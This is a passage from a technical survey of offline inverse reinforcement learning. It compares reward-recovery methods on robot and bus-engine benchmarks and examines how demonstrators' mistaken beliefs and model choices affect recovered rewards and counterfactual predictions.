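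The comparison favours Offline ML-IRL in one respect, because it used a large set of other transitions as well as the demonstrations. Behavioural cloning and ValueDICE used only the demonstrations, so their scores don't change with the transition data. The advantage of Offline ML-IRL therefore reflects both the extra data and a method that can use them, and doesn't isolate the value of a transition model. Zeng and colleagues also left out IQ-Learn because its performance was unstable. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) reports the same instability and suggests that a poor approximation of the soft $Q$ function may cause it.

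None of these returns measures how accurate the recovered reward is, even though the simulator's true reward was available and would have allowed a direct comparison with an anchor.

### Why CLARE's results disagree

CLARE's scores in that table are very different from those published by its developers, Yue and colleagues. They report 4,889 on half-cheetah with 5,000 demonstrator records and 5,000 medium ones, while Zeng and colleagues found 841. CLARE had the highest return in 11 of the 12 settings that Yue and colleagues tested.

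CLARE's tendency to imitate the whole pool of records, which Zeng and colleagues blame, can't fully explain its collapse on half-cheetah. A policy that copied the medium performer perfectly would earn about 4,700 there, nearly six times what they measured for CLARE. On hopper, CLARE earned 3,015 in their test, more than twice the medium performer's 1,423. An unbalanced pool doesn't by itself cause a collapse, since Yue and colleagues got 4,754 on half-cheetah with 2,000 demonstrator records and 50,000 medium ones. But the imbalance in Zeng and colleagues' test was larger, at about 200 to one.

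Differences in tuning or implementation seem more likely. Yue and colleagues tried three values of the uncertainty threshold on each task and reported the best. On the walker with random data, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the return from 2,990 to 1,083. For both the medium and medium-replay data, Zeng and colleagues also report the same CLARE results on half-cheetah with 5,000 demonstration steps as with 10,000. Independent runs would be very unlikely to produce these results, which match to the second decimal place, including the spread between seeds.

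Yue and colleagues tested a simple combination of IRL with a conservative model-based planner, which is similar to Offline ML-IRL, and its return never exceeded 114 in any setting. Each team therefore found that a method similar to the other's barely worked on some tasks.

Ahn and colleagues later ran both methods for comparison with OffSim. On half-cheetah, with 10,000 demonstrator and 10,000 medium records, CLARE scored 4,770 and Offline ML-IRL scored 9,468. Offline ML-IRL scored higher in all 15 settings, sometimes by very little. Its advantage over CLARE is therefore probably real, but CLARE's collapse in the earlier table probably isn't typical.

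### OffSim's results

OffSim had the highest return in 13 of those 15 settings. Each setting used 20,000 records, either all from one source or half from each of two. Offline ML-IRL beat it in the other two, by 4,062 to 3,980 on the walker with medium data and by 7,677 to 5,437 on half-cheetah with medium and random data. Some of OffSim's leads were tiny, such as 5,274 to 5,270 on half-cheetah with medium data, and Ahn and colleagues don't report how much returns varied across their seven seeds.

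In six of the settings the demonstrator was the medium performer, which makes the returns even harder to interpret as evidence about rewards. In one of them, Offline ML-IRL earned 7,677 and its demonstrator earned 5,035. That is a success if the goal is to train a robot, but a reward that accurately explained the demonstrator's behaviour would also have to explain its much slower running.

Ahn and colleagues tested the reward function separately on held-out records. On half-cheetah, where rewards can range from $-1$ to 1, it gave the demonstrator's transitions an average reward of 0.9999 and the medium performer's 0.18. The function separates the two sources impressively well, but an average so close to the maximum means that nearly all of the demonstrator's transitions receive almost the same reward. The rewards therefore give very little information about which of the demonstrator's steps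 were better than others.

### When other people's records help

The machine example has so far assumed that all records come from one owner. But an analyst who needs 400 observations of kept machines to estimate the wear probability precisely can take them from any owner of the same machines, because that probability doesn't depend on the owner's preferences. Other owners' choices don't help estimate the first owner's preferences, so the analyst must estimate those from the first owner's choices alone.

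Adding other owners' records works only if they describe the same dynamics. Suppose the other owners listen to their machines and keep only the quiet ones, but nobody records the noise. The machines they keep will wear out less often than the first owner's, so adding their records will make the estimated wear probability worse, and a larger sample won't reveal this bias.

The extra records also have to come from relevant places. Yue and colleagues measured this by adding 5,000 other records to 5,000 demonstrator records.

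| Robot | Demonstrator only | With random data | With medium data | With more demonstrator data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,858 | 2,974 | 3,613 | 4,991 |
| Hopper | 1,886 | 1,892 | 2,135 | 2,605 |
| Ant | 1,978 | 1,960 | 3,879 | 3,940 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,714 | 1,114 | 4,889 | 4,975 |

Medium data helped on every robot, while random data made little difference on three and hurt performance on half-cheetah. A robot that moves at random rarely gets up to a run, so its records contain little about running. But a better transition model may not explain all the gains from medium data. On the walker, the ant (a four-legged robot) and half-cheetah, the final return was within 5 per cent of the medium performer's, so CLARE may partly have learned to behave like the medium performer. This explanation calls for caution, because on half-cheetah CLARE reached about the same return without any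 medium data (last column).

OffSim made better use of random data than IQ-Learn or behavioural cloning did. On half-cheetah, its return was 11,215 with 20,000 demonstrator records and 11,594 when random records replaced half of them. The extended version used for mixed data also receives labels identifying the good records, but its return was still 11,320 with the required margin between the two sources set to zero. Replacing half the demonstrator records with random ones reduced IQ-Learn's return from 2,051 to 1.89 and behavioural cloning's from 2,290 to 1.21, presumably because both imitated the random records.

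This weakness comes from imitating everything in the pool, which model-free methods don't have to do. The second network in GLADIUS predicts $V_Q(s')$ from a state and an action, and anyone's transitions could help train it. The analyst would use only the demonstrator's records for the likelihood and all the records for the prediction. Kang and colleagues trained both networks on the demonstrator's records, so their experiments don't measure how much this would help.

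For some questions, no additional data exist. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025) consider recordings of animal behaviour, for which they regard a learned dynamics model as undesirable or infeasible. Their method estimates a distribution of rewards for each state and action instead of a single number. Offline ML-IRL scored poorly in their tests on risk-sensitive robot tasks, and they note that it needs additional data from non-experts.

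### What a penalty can do

A conservative penalty discourages a policy from entering states that are missing from the data. This is useful when the policy will act in the real world and the data already contain an acceptable way to behave. The penalty adds no information about the missing states, however, so it does not help infer what the demonstrator preferred.

The right strength is also hard to choose from records alone. Yue and colleagues could compare thresholds in a simulator, but a hospital can't test them on patients. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem in theory by making the penalty at least as large as the possible error in the average future value, so the estimated reward never exceeds the true one. A penalty based on the spread of an ensemble's predictions doesn't guarantee this, because all the networks may be wrong in the same way.

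A penalty doesn't require a transition model. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, objects that the learned model in Offline ML-IRL makes it complicated and less stable, and penalises the $Q$ function directly. The method alternates between fitting $Q$ to the current reward and fitting the reward to the current $Q$. While fitting $Q$, it adds the term

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

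where both averages run over the records and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The term lowers $Q$ for actions in general and raises it for recorded ones.

For softmax choices, the log of the sum in this penalty is $V_Q(s)$, and $V_Q(s)-Q(s,a)$ equals $-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$. The penalty is therefore $\alpha$ times the behavioural cloning loss, applied to every record in the pool. If most of the pool comes from a mediocre performer, the penalty pulls $Q$ towards that performer's choices.

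The penalty also causes nearly all of the change in the reward. Park fits the reward to $Q(s,a)-\beta V_Q(s')$, which is the soft Bellman equation solved for the reward. With no penalty, a flexible reward and plenty of data, this step exactly undoes the previous one, so the reward stays where it started. Park's proof of convergence assumes that each round brings any two candidate rewards closer together, which is false in this case. The method also has no fixed reference for the reward.

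Park reports that BiCQL-ML outperformed behavioural cloning, ValueDICE and DAC on simulated robots. None of those three uses a transition model, so these comparisons can't show whether removing the model from Offline ML-IRL was an improvement.

### Rewards at mileages nobody reaches

The bus-engine experiment shows the effect of thin data more directly, because Kang and colleagues published the reward recovered at each mileage. The table shows their run with 1,000 buses. The counts cover only the test records, which are a fifth of the total, so a mileage with a count of zero had at most a few training records.

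| Mileage | Times the manager kept the engine | True reward | GLADIUS | GLADIUS error | Nested fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,994 | −1 | −1.000 | 0.0% | −1.012 |
| 2 | 1,409 | −2 | −1.935 | 3.3% | −2.023 |
| 3 | 1,060 | −3 | −2.966 | 1.1% | −3.035 |
| 4 | 543 | −4 | −3.998 | 0.1% | −4.047 |
| 5 | 274 | −5 | −4.966 | 0.7% | −5.058 |
| 6 | 35 | −6 | −5.904 | 1.6% | −6.070 |
| 7 | 8 | −7 | −6.769 | 3.3% | −7.082 |
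| 8 | 1 | −8 | −7.633 | 4.6% | −8.093 |
| 9 | 0 | −9 | −8.497 | 5.6% | −9.105 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −9.361 | 6.4% | −10.117 |

The nested fixed-point method is about 1.2 per cent off at every mileage, and Offline ML-IRL about 1.3 per cent. GLADIUS is mostly more accurate than both up to mileage 5, and then gets steadily worse. Only 44 of the 11,324 records come from mileages above 5, so those errors hardly affect an average over the records. If every mileage from 1 to 10 counted equally, GLADIUS's average error would be 2.7 per cent, and it would rank last instead of first.

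The two methods that were more accurate at high mileage used both the exact transition probabilities and the correct formula for the reward, a fixed cost per unit of mileage. Their better results therefore can't be credited to the transition model alone. Their percentage error is constant because of the formula. The nested method, for example, estimated the cost per unit as 1.012 instead of 1 and multiplied it by the mileage, so its error was 1.2% at every mileage.

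The reward equation confirms that the formula deserves the credit. At mileage 10,

$$r(10,\text{keep})=\log\pi(\text{keep}\mid 10)+V(10)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid 10,\text{keep}].$$

An exact transition model supplies the probabilities in the last term, but it can't supply $\pi(\text{keep}\mid 10)$ when nobody has observed a manager's decision at mileage 10. If the nested method had used a separate reward for each mileage, it could have fitted any number there. The experiment doesn't directly separate the effect of the transitions from that of the formula, because it includes no method that has only one of them.

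GLADIUS also did well partly by luck, because the true reward is a straight line. Between mileages 7 and 10, its estimate falls by 0.864 for each extra unit, so it continues in a straight line that is only slightly too shallow. If the true reward instead fell by 2 for each unit above 5, it would be $-15$ at mileage 10. Both the network and the linear formula could then be badly wrong, and the few records above mileage 5 would do little to reveal the error.

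### Known resets and physical laws

Knowledge of the dynamics helps in a different part of the calculation. Replacing an engine always resets the mileage to 1, so with replacement as the anchor,

$$V(s)=-5-\log\pi(\text{replace}\mid s)+\beta V(1).$$

With this knowledge, the analyst needs no transition records for this step, which would otherwise require estimating what follows a replacement at every mileage. A penalty for uncertainty would only distort these values, and extra records could at best confirm what the analyst already knows. The analyst still needs data on how often managers replace engines at each mileage.

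A physical law can do the same for dynamics that vary continuously. Under constant braking force, for example, a vehicle's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. An analyst can therefore multiply the distance measured in tests at 50 kilometres an hour by four to predict the distance at 100, even if no driver in the records went that fast. Nothing ensures that a general-purpose network trained on the same tests will predict this distance correctly, and the networks in an ensemble might all give the same wrong answer. The law can fail if the brakes overheat at high speed, so the analyst needs a reason to think it holds outside the range of the tests.

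Assumptions about data coverage and about the structure of the environment are partly interchangeable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* points out that the existence of a single data set covering every policy an analyst might consider might itself imply a restriction on the dynamics. In an environment with many states and unrestricted dynamics, different policies can reach too many different states for one data set to cover them all.

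Analysts can partly test an assumed structure by holding out some of their data. In the bus problem, they could fit the reward to decisions at mileages 1 to 4, predict the replacement rates at 5 and 6, and compare the predictions with the records. A straight-line cost that failed this test would be a poor guide to mileage 10. Passing would show that it can predict some decisions outside the range used to fit it, though it could still be wrong at mileage 10.

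## Whether the demonstrator believed the dynamics the analyst estimates

Even if the bus company has plenty of records at every mileage and the analyst's transition model is exactly right, the recovered reward can still be wrong, because managers act on their expectations, which may differ from what the records show. Most of the methods described so far assume rational expectations, meaning that what the demonstrator expects matches what actually happens. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and point out that model-free methods also make it, though less visibly.

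### Two owners who behave alike

Two hypothetical owners of the two-state machine differ only in how likely they think a good machine is to wear out and in their reward for running one. The informed owner knows that the probability is 0.2, and her reward is $-0.51$. The pessimistic owner thinks the probability is 0.4, and her reward is $-0.22$. Both replace a good machine 10 per cent of the time and a worn one 50 per cent of the time, because the pessimist's higher reward for running a good machine exactly offsets her higher estimate of wear.

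These numbers come from the earlier example of an analyst who had seen too few machines, but here the owner is the one who is mistaken about the wear probability. An analyst with a perfect estimate of that probability recovers $-0.51$ for both owners, which is wrong for the pessimist. To recover her reward correctly, the analyst would have to use the incorrect wear probability that she believed.

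Let $b(s'\mid s,a)$ be the demonstrator's beliefs about transitions. If the analyst uses the true $p$, and the demonstrator is right about what follows the anchor action, the recovered reward is

$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}\{b(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\}V(s'),$$

where $V$ is the value function as the demonstrator sees it. Optimism about an action therefore looks like a liking for it, and pessimism looks like a dislike. For the pessimistic owner the extra term is $0.9\times0.2\times(-1.61)=-0.29$. If the demonstrator is also wrong about the anchor, the analyst gets $V$ wrong as well, and the error can reach every other reward.

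Dropping the transition model doesn't help. A regression of $V(s')$ on recorded transitions averages over machines that actually wore out or didn't, so it gives $-7.30$ for a good machine that the owner keeps, while the pessimist's forecast is $-7.62$. More records only bring the regression closer to $-7.30$. The corrections for estimation error have the same problem, since they compare predictions with recorded next states. If the analyst's first model happened to match the pessimist's beliefs, the correction would move the model towards the true dynamics and the estimated reward away from her actual reward.

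Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who pay for serial fiction one episode at a time. Nobody knows how to specify what readers expect from the next episode, so a model-free method that uses the actual next episode is attractive. The method still assumes that readers' expectations are right on average. If readers habitually expect the story to get better than it does, the method will overstate how much they enjoy the episode they are buying.

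A model-based analyst has an advantage if the demonstrator's beliefs are available, perhaps from a survey, because the analyst can replace $p$ with $b$ in the equations. A model-free analyst would need transitions drawn from those beliefs, but observed transitions come from the actual dynamics.

People don't always act on what they say in surveys. *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) reports an experiment in which college players stated targets that were more aggressive than their optimal ones, but centred their actual serves much closer to the optimum. The players named targets, not probabilities, so this is only indirect evidence about beliefs, but it is a reason to check survey answers against behaviour.

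### What can separate a belief from a preference

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, beliefs add $nk(n-1)$ unknowns to the $nk$ unknown rewards, but the choice probabilities still provide only $n(k-1)$ numbers. The two-state machine has eight unknowns and two observed numbers, so the choice probabilities alone cannot determine both the rewards and the beliefs.

One possibility is to know the reward. Suppose the owner's accounts show that running a good machine costs 0.22 in the units of reward. The choices then determine the wear probability she believes in, if she is right about the other transitions:

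$$-7.080=-0.223+0.9\times[(1-b)\times(-6.974)+b\times(-8.584)],$$

which gives $b=0.4$. In larger problems even a fully known reward isn't enough, because there are still more beliefs than choice probabilities, and the analyst has to restrict the beliefs as well.

An analyst could also watch the same person in several tasks. If replacement became cheaper, the two owners would no longer behave alike. But in the earlier example of a price cut, their replacement rates would differ by only a percentage point or two, so the analyst would need thousands of decisions to tell them apart.

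Telling the owners the true wear probability would work much better. The informed owner would behave as before, while the pessimist, if she believed the figure, would replace 58 per cent of worn machines instead of 50. Roughly 160 decisions about worn machines would be enough to detect this change with reasonable confidence. Cao and colleagues show that two different environments can identify the reward, but their result cannot replace this test because it assumes the analyst knows the transition probabilities the demonstrator used in each environment.

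The analyst can also restrict what the demonstrator might believe. For example, the analyst might assume that a driver understands how cars move in general but may misjudge how slippery the road is, which leaves one unknown belief instead of thousands. This helps only if the reward is restricted too. In the machine example, even one unknown wear probability prevents the analyst from determining the reward if the reward for running a good machine can take any value.

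### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

In 2016 Michael Herman and colleagues published a method, which worked on finite tables, for estimating rewards and dynamics together, so that choices as well as recorded transitions could inform the dynamics. In 2018 Siddharth Reddy and colleagues represented the demonstrator's $Q$ function with a neural network and kept the Bellman error small across all states and actions, so they didn't have to solve the decision problem for every guess. Their method doesn't extend easily to continuous actions.

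Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended joint estimation to large continuous problems. They look for a reward $r_\theta$ and a set of believed transitions $b_\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{records}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\lambda\log b_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the softmax behaviour of someone who has the reward $r_\theta$ and plans with the beliefs $b_\theta$. The first term measures how well this behaviour explains the recorded choices. The second is the analyst's prior before seeing the choices, which favours beliefs under which the recorded transitions were likely. The weight $\lambda$ sets how accurate the analyst assumes the demonstrator's beliefs to be. With $\lambda=0$, only the choices shape the estimated beliefs. With $\lambda=1$, the objective is the ordinary joint likelihood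 of choices and transitions. A very large $\lambda$ forces the beliefs to match the recorded transitions.

The prior is essential because joint estimation without one cannot generally determine the reward, as Wei and colleagues prove. If the believed transitions change by $\Delta b$, changing the reward by $-\beta\,\Delta b\,V$ leaves every value and choice unchanged. Wei and colleagues conclude that the method of Herman and colleagues, which has no such prior, cannot in general recover the reward accurately.

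The same argument limits their method. If the reward can take any value in every state and action, the first term can reach its maximum under any beliefs. The second term alone then determines the estimated beliefs, which match the actual transition frequencies for any $\lambda$ above zero. For the pessimistic owner, the method would give a wear probability of 0.2 and a reward of $-0.51$, the same as if the analyst had assumed rational expectations. It can detect a false belief only if something restricts the reward. Wei and colleagues say that the prior reduces the ambiguity only "to some extent".

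### Why a strong prior makes the policy cautious

They mainly want to train good policies, and a strong prior has a useful side effect here. They start from the decomposition of Zeng and colleagues, in which the likelihood of the choices reduces to the demonstrator's total reward minus $V_\theta(s_0)$, the value the learner expects from the start, plus an error term for the model's mistakes along the demonstrator's path. A large $\lambda$ makes the error term small, and the demonstrator's total reward doesn't involve $b_\theta$, so the choice of beliefs can raise the objective only by lowering $V_\theta(s_0)$. The prior prevents this where there are records, but everywhere else the fitted beliefs become as unfavourable to the learner as possible.

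A sensible newcomer to a hospital might reason in a similar way. Competent nurses never give two particular drugs together, so the newcomer assumes that doing so would cause something bad. In the earlier version of this example, the analyst attributed the nurses' behaviour to dislike. Wei and colleagues' approach instead favours bad consequences as the explanation, without a separate conservative penalty. But it does this for every untried action, including harmless ones that nobody had a reason to try.

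With a weak prior, the beliefs err in the other direction, because the method can explain an expert's action by making its imagined consequences better than the real ones. Wei and colleagues showed this in a small experiment. The demonstrator crossed a five-by-five grid from the lower left corner to the upper right, with a discount factor of 0.7, and the data contained 100 trajectories of 50 steps. The reward was expressed as the log of a probability for each square, so that the true goal had probability 1.

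| Method | Probability on the goal | Probability on the goal and the two squares beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Transition model estimated first, then fixed | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Joint, $\lambda=0.001$ | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Joint, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Joint, $\lambda=10$ | 0.41 | 0.89 |

Diagonal moves were impossible on this grid, but the fitted models allowed some. With a weak prior, these imaginary moves tended to point towards the goal. The model estimated first also produced many of them, but in random directions. Stronger priors reduced their number.

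Wei and colleagues also ran two versions of the method on the hopper, half-cheetah and walker, with ten demonstrations and the same three kinds of transition data that Zeng and colleagues used. BM-IRL optimises the full objective, and RM-IRL uses the shortcut for strong priors. One of the two had the highest return in six of the nine settings and came very close in two more. Offline ML-IRL was clearly better in the ninth, half-cheetah with medium-replay data, perhaps because the worst-case model was too conservative there. BM-IRL beat RM-IRL in seven settings but was less stable in training. The scores for the competing methods came from Zeng and colleagues, so they include the doubtful CLARE results.

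None of these demonstrators had false beliefs. The grid's demonstrator knew the rules, and the robots' demonstrators learned in the same simulator used to test the results. A strong prior was therefore correct in every experiment, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the method would recover a mistaken belief. Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

Their performance bound shows why the two aims pull apart. The gap in return between learner and demonstrator is at most

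$$\frac{\epsilon_\pi}{1-\beta}+\frac{\beta(C+1)R_{\max}}{(1-\beta)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon_b},$$

where $\epsilon_\pi$ measures the error in the policy, $\epsilon_b$ measures how far the fitted beliefs are from the true transitions, $C$ limits how much more often the learner visits a state and action than the demonstrator does, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward plus the log of the number of actions. A perfectly recovered false belief counts as an error in this bound. An analyst who wants to help the pessimistic owner needs two transition models, hers to recover the reward and an accurate one to plan with it.

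### Tennis serves and a known reward

Tennis has an unusually clear reward. In a service game, one player serves every point and wins the game by taking at least four points and leading by at least two. An analyst can reasonably give the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) used this reward to estimate what top male players believe about their own serves.

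The server aims each serve to the receiver's left, right or body. He needs to know how likely a serve in each direction is to land in, and how likely he is to win the rally if it does. These probabilities depend on the score and on the directions of the previous two first serves. Estimating them all separately would take 4,536 parameters for each pair of players, so Anderson and colleagues described them with 32.

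They first estimated the probabilities from the observed outcomes. Then they estimated them again, assuming the server chose well. They solved his decision problem for each candidate set of probabilities and looked for the set that best explained both his choices and the outcomes. They interpret this second set as his beliefs. In the notation of Wei and colleagues, this method is joint estimation with $\lambda=1$ and a known reward. Including the outcomes in the fit pulls the estimated beliefs towards the truth, so the players' real beliefs could be further from it.

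The answer depended on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. If Nadal is assumed to plan the whole game when serving to Federer, the beliefs that best fit his play imply that he wins 64 per cent of his service games, whereas he actually won 79 per cent. If he is assumed to think only about the current point, they imply 81 per cent, and his mistakes are mostly about which direction works best. Of the ten pairings of server and receiver, planning the whole game gave the best fit in one, planning one point in four, and planning a single serve in three. A purely descriptive model fitted best in the other two. So even when the reward is known, the analyst can't identify beliefs without also assuming how people plan.

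Anderson and colleagues conclude that the servers' main problem is false beliefs, not an inability to optimise. Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 92 per cent by choosing the best serve direction under the probabilities estimated from outcomes. This assumes that Djokovic doesn't adapt, though he eventually would. Picking the best of several noisy estimates also exaggerates the gain, but Anderson and colleagues still found gains after allowing for uncertainty in the probabilities.

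There are reasons to doubt that the players are this wrong. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit the theory of optimal play very closely. Anderson and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two results to their allowance for previous serves. Without it, their test rejects equal win rates across serve directions for only two of the ten pairings. Yet in eight of the ten, they found no statistically significant effect of previous serves on the outcomes. Anderson and colleagues' study demonstrates well how to estimate beliefs, but it is weaker evidence that these beliefs are false.

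### A taste for long rallies

Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, uses the same volunteer-run database to study how much risk players take when serving, but explains their choices very differently. A safer serve lands in more often but is easier to return. He assumes that players know their chances and optimise perfectly, but may enjoy winning a long rally more than winning with the serve alone.

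Let $x$ be the probability that a serve lands in. Once it has, the server wins the point outright with probability $f(x)$ and wins it in a rally with probability $k(x)$. In Dupuy's model the player values a serve that lands in at

$$f(x)+(1+\delta)\,k(x),$$

where $\delta$ is the extra weight on rallies. The average estimate of $\delta$ across 151 men was about a third, and it was positive for 119 of them. Setting $\delta$ to zero would make most players serve more aggressively, especially on second serves. They would win 0.4 percentage points more of the points on their serve, and on average about \$33,000 more in expected prize money at a Grand Slam tournament.

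But a false belief would produce exactly the same serves. Dividing the formula by $1+\delta$ changes no choices and leaves $f(x)/(1+\delta)+k(x)$. This is the objective of a player who cares only about winning and underestimates how often his serve wins the point outright. With $\delta$ equal to a third, he thinks his serve wins outright three-quarters as often as it does. The average player wins 36 per cent of points outright when his first serve lands in, so he would have to believe the figure is 27 per cent.

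Dupuy considers two other explanations, saving energy and fear of double faults, and argues against both. He doesn't test whether players misjudge their serves, and serve records alone couldn't show whether a player misjudges his serve or likes rallies. The difference matters for advice, because showing a player his true statistics should change his serve if he has misjudged it, but not if he likes rallies.

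### Whether to assume that beliefs are correct

Critics of joint estimation can object that it gives the analyst much more freedom but almost no additional information. An analyst who can choose both the reward and the beliefs can explain nearly any behaviour, and the estimates will tend to reflect the prior. Assuming rational expectations at least ties the beliefs to the estimated dynamics, which other people can check against the records.

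The usual reply is that assuming correct beliefs is also a restriction, and often a false one. Rawat and Rust cite the tennis study and a 2025 study by Mu and colleagues, which traced mistakes in laboratory experiments to beliefs that departed from Bayes' rule. Setting $b=p$ ignores the uncertainty about beliefs, so the confidence interval around the reward will be too narrow.

The critics of joint estimation are right about the default case. With a flexible reward and one unchanging environment, it can't tell the pessimistic owner from the informed one, so estimating beliefs as well adds nothing. It becomes worthwhile when the analyst knows the reward, can restrict it for good reasons, or has seen how people respond to new information. Otherwise, how far to trust rational expectations depends on the demonstrator's experience. The assumption is safer for a maintenance manager who has watched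 hundreds of engines age, and so has had many chances to correct a bad forecast, than for a patient choosing a treatment for the first time.

An analyst who can't determine what the demonstrator believed can still report how much the recovered rewards depend on it. For the machine owner, each increase of 0.1 in the believed wear probability raises the recovered reward for running a good machine by about 0.14. If she might believe anything from 0.1 to 0.4, that reward lies between $-0.66$ and $-0.22$. The reward for running a worn machine is $-1.55$ across this range, so it is between 0.9 and 1.3 lower per period than the reward for running a good one.

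## Which counterfactual questions need a transition model

Suppose the analyst knows what the machine owner believes and has recovered her reward correctly. Analysts usually want the reward so they can answer a counterfactual question. Whether that question needs an explicit transition model depends on what changes in the counterfactual. The method used to recover the reward doesn't determine this, so an analyst who used GLADIUS may need a transition model afterwards, and one who used the nested fixed-point method may have no further use for theirs.

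| What changes | Example | Does the analyst need an explicit transition model? | What the data must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision rule under evaluation | Replace every worn machine | No | The states and actions that the rule leads to |
| The reward | A rebate on replacements | No | The states and actions that the new behaviour leads to |
| The available actions, by removal | A ban on replacing good machines | No | The remaining actions, in the states that the new behaviour leads to |
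| The available actions, by addition | A new kind of overhaul | Yes, for the new action | The old actions, plus outside evidence on what the new one costs and does |
| The dynamics | A lubricant that slows wear | Yes, for the transitions that change | The unchanged transitions, plus outside evidence on the changed ones |

The answer to every question in the table depends on the transitions. In rows marked "no", the recorded next states are still valid examples of what would happen, so the analyst can average over them directly, without a transition model. This fails if changing the reward also indirectly changes the dynamics, as often happens with taxes.

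### Comparing decision rules with the log of the choice probabilities

For comparing decision rules, the analyst doesn't even need the reward. The softmax rule says that $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and writing out $Q$ gives

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')-V(s).$$

Now let someone follow any rule $\mu$ from a starting state $s_0$, and add up the discounted values of $\log\pi$ along the way:

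$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t\beta^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t\beta^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t\{\beta^{t+1}V(s_{t+1})-\beta^tV(s_t)\}\Big].$$

The terms in the last sum cancel in pairs, as they do under any potential shaping, and only $-V(s_0)$ remains. Writing $J(\mu;r)$ for the expected total reward of the rule, this means

$$J(\mu;\log\pi)=J(\mu;r)-\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)].$$

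The last term is the same for every rule, so it cancels in comparisons, and van der Laan and colleagues can use $\log\pi$ in place of the reward.

The table checks it for three rules in the machine example, starting from a good machine.

| Rule | Total with the true reward | Total with the log of the choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own behaviour | −11.06 | −4.09 |
| Replace every worn machine and no good ones | −8.92 | −1.95 |
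| Never replace | −11.81 | −4.83 |

The values in each row differ by 6.97, the negative of the owner's value for a good machine. An analyst who knew only the choice probabilities could therefore rank the rules, and calculate how much better one is than another, without an anchor action. Repeated regressions on recorded next states can supply the totals.

The owner seems to do worse than a simple rule because these totals leave out her private shocks. She replaces a good machine mostly when something the analyst can't see makes that convenient. With the shocks included, her total is $-6.97$, while a rule that ignores them still averages $-8.92$. Advice to her should be based on the comparison that includes the shocks.

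The substitution works only with the discount factor behind the original choices. If the analyst evaluates the rules with another discount factor, $\gamma$, the values no longer cancel completely, and an extra term remains:

$$(\beta-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tV(s_{t+1})\Big].$$

This term depends on which states the rule leads to. Suppose a prospective buyer of the business cares much less about the future than the owner does, with a discount factor of 0.5. With the true reward, never replacing a machine scores $-1.37$ and replacing every worn one scores $-1.48$, so the buyer should never replace. With $\log\pi$ as the reward, the scores are $-0.41$ and $-0.32$, which reverses the ranking. An analyst with a correct anchor can avoid this reversal by recovering the reward at the owner's discount factor and evaluating it at the buyer's. Van der Laan and colleagues give an estimator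 for that case.

New transition probabilities cause the same trouble, as they do for shaping terms in general.

### Adding an intervention to the reward

Suppose the manufacturer offers a rebate on every replacement, worth one unit of reward to the owner. Kang and colleagues describe how to predict the effect without a transition model. The analyst starts with the recovered reward $\hat r$ and adds the intervention, $\Delta(s,a)$, which here is 1 for replacing and 0 for keeping:

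$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\Delta(s,a).$$

The analyst then labels each recorded transition with its new reward, so that $(s,a,s')$ becomes $(s,a,\hat r_{\text{new}},s')$. Finally, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm learns a policy from the relabelled records. Kang and colleagues suggest Conservative Q-Learning, which penalises high values for actions missing from the records.

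This works because the rebate doesn't change how machines wear. A good machine that the owner keeps still wears out one time in five, so the old records are as good as new ones for estimating that rate.

Standard offline reinforcement learning looks for the best policy, but the analyst may want to know what this owner would actually do. A perfect maximiser with her rewards would replace every worn machine and no good ones, with or without the rebate, so an analyst who ran a standard algorithm before and after would conclude that the rebate has no effect. Under the softmax rule, the rebate works like the earlier price cut, and she replaces 22 per cent of good machines and 63 per cent of worn ones.

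To predict behaviour, the analyst should therefore use a softmax version of the algorithm, with the same amount of noise as in the original choices. A conservative penalty favours the actions in the records, so predictions made with it will tend to understate how much behaviour changes. A hospital that wants a safe new treatment policy might accept that, but a manufacturer forecasting sales would not.

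Adding a fixed amount to the reward has the same effect on behaviour whichever member of the shaping family the analyst starts from, so even $\log\pi$ plus the rebate gives the correct replacement rates of 22 and 63 per cent. The result can change if the analyst describes the same rebate as a one-third cut in the cost of replacement. With the true cost of 3, this is still a cut of 1. With $\log\pi$ as the reward, however, replacement appears to cost 2.30 for a good machine and 0.69 for a worn one, and cutting those costs by a third predicts replacement rates of 19 and 55 per cent. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues on the wider point that some counterfactuals are robust to the choice of normalisation while others are sensitive to it.

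A real rebate also comes in money, which the analyst has to convert into units of reward. The analyst can't estimate the conversion rate from choices between replacing and keeping unless prices or wages vary in the records.

### Taking an action away

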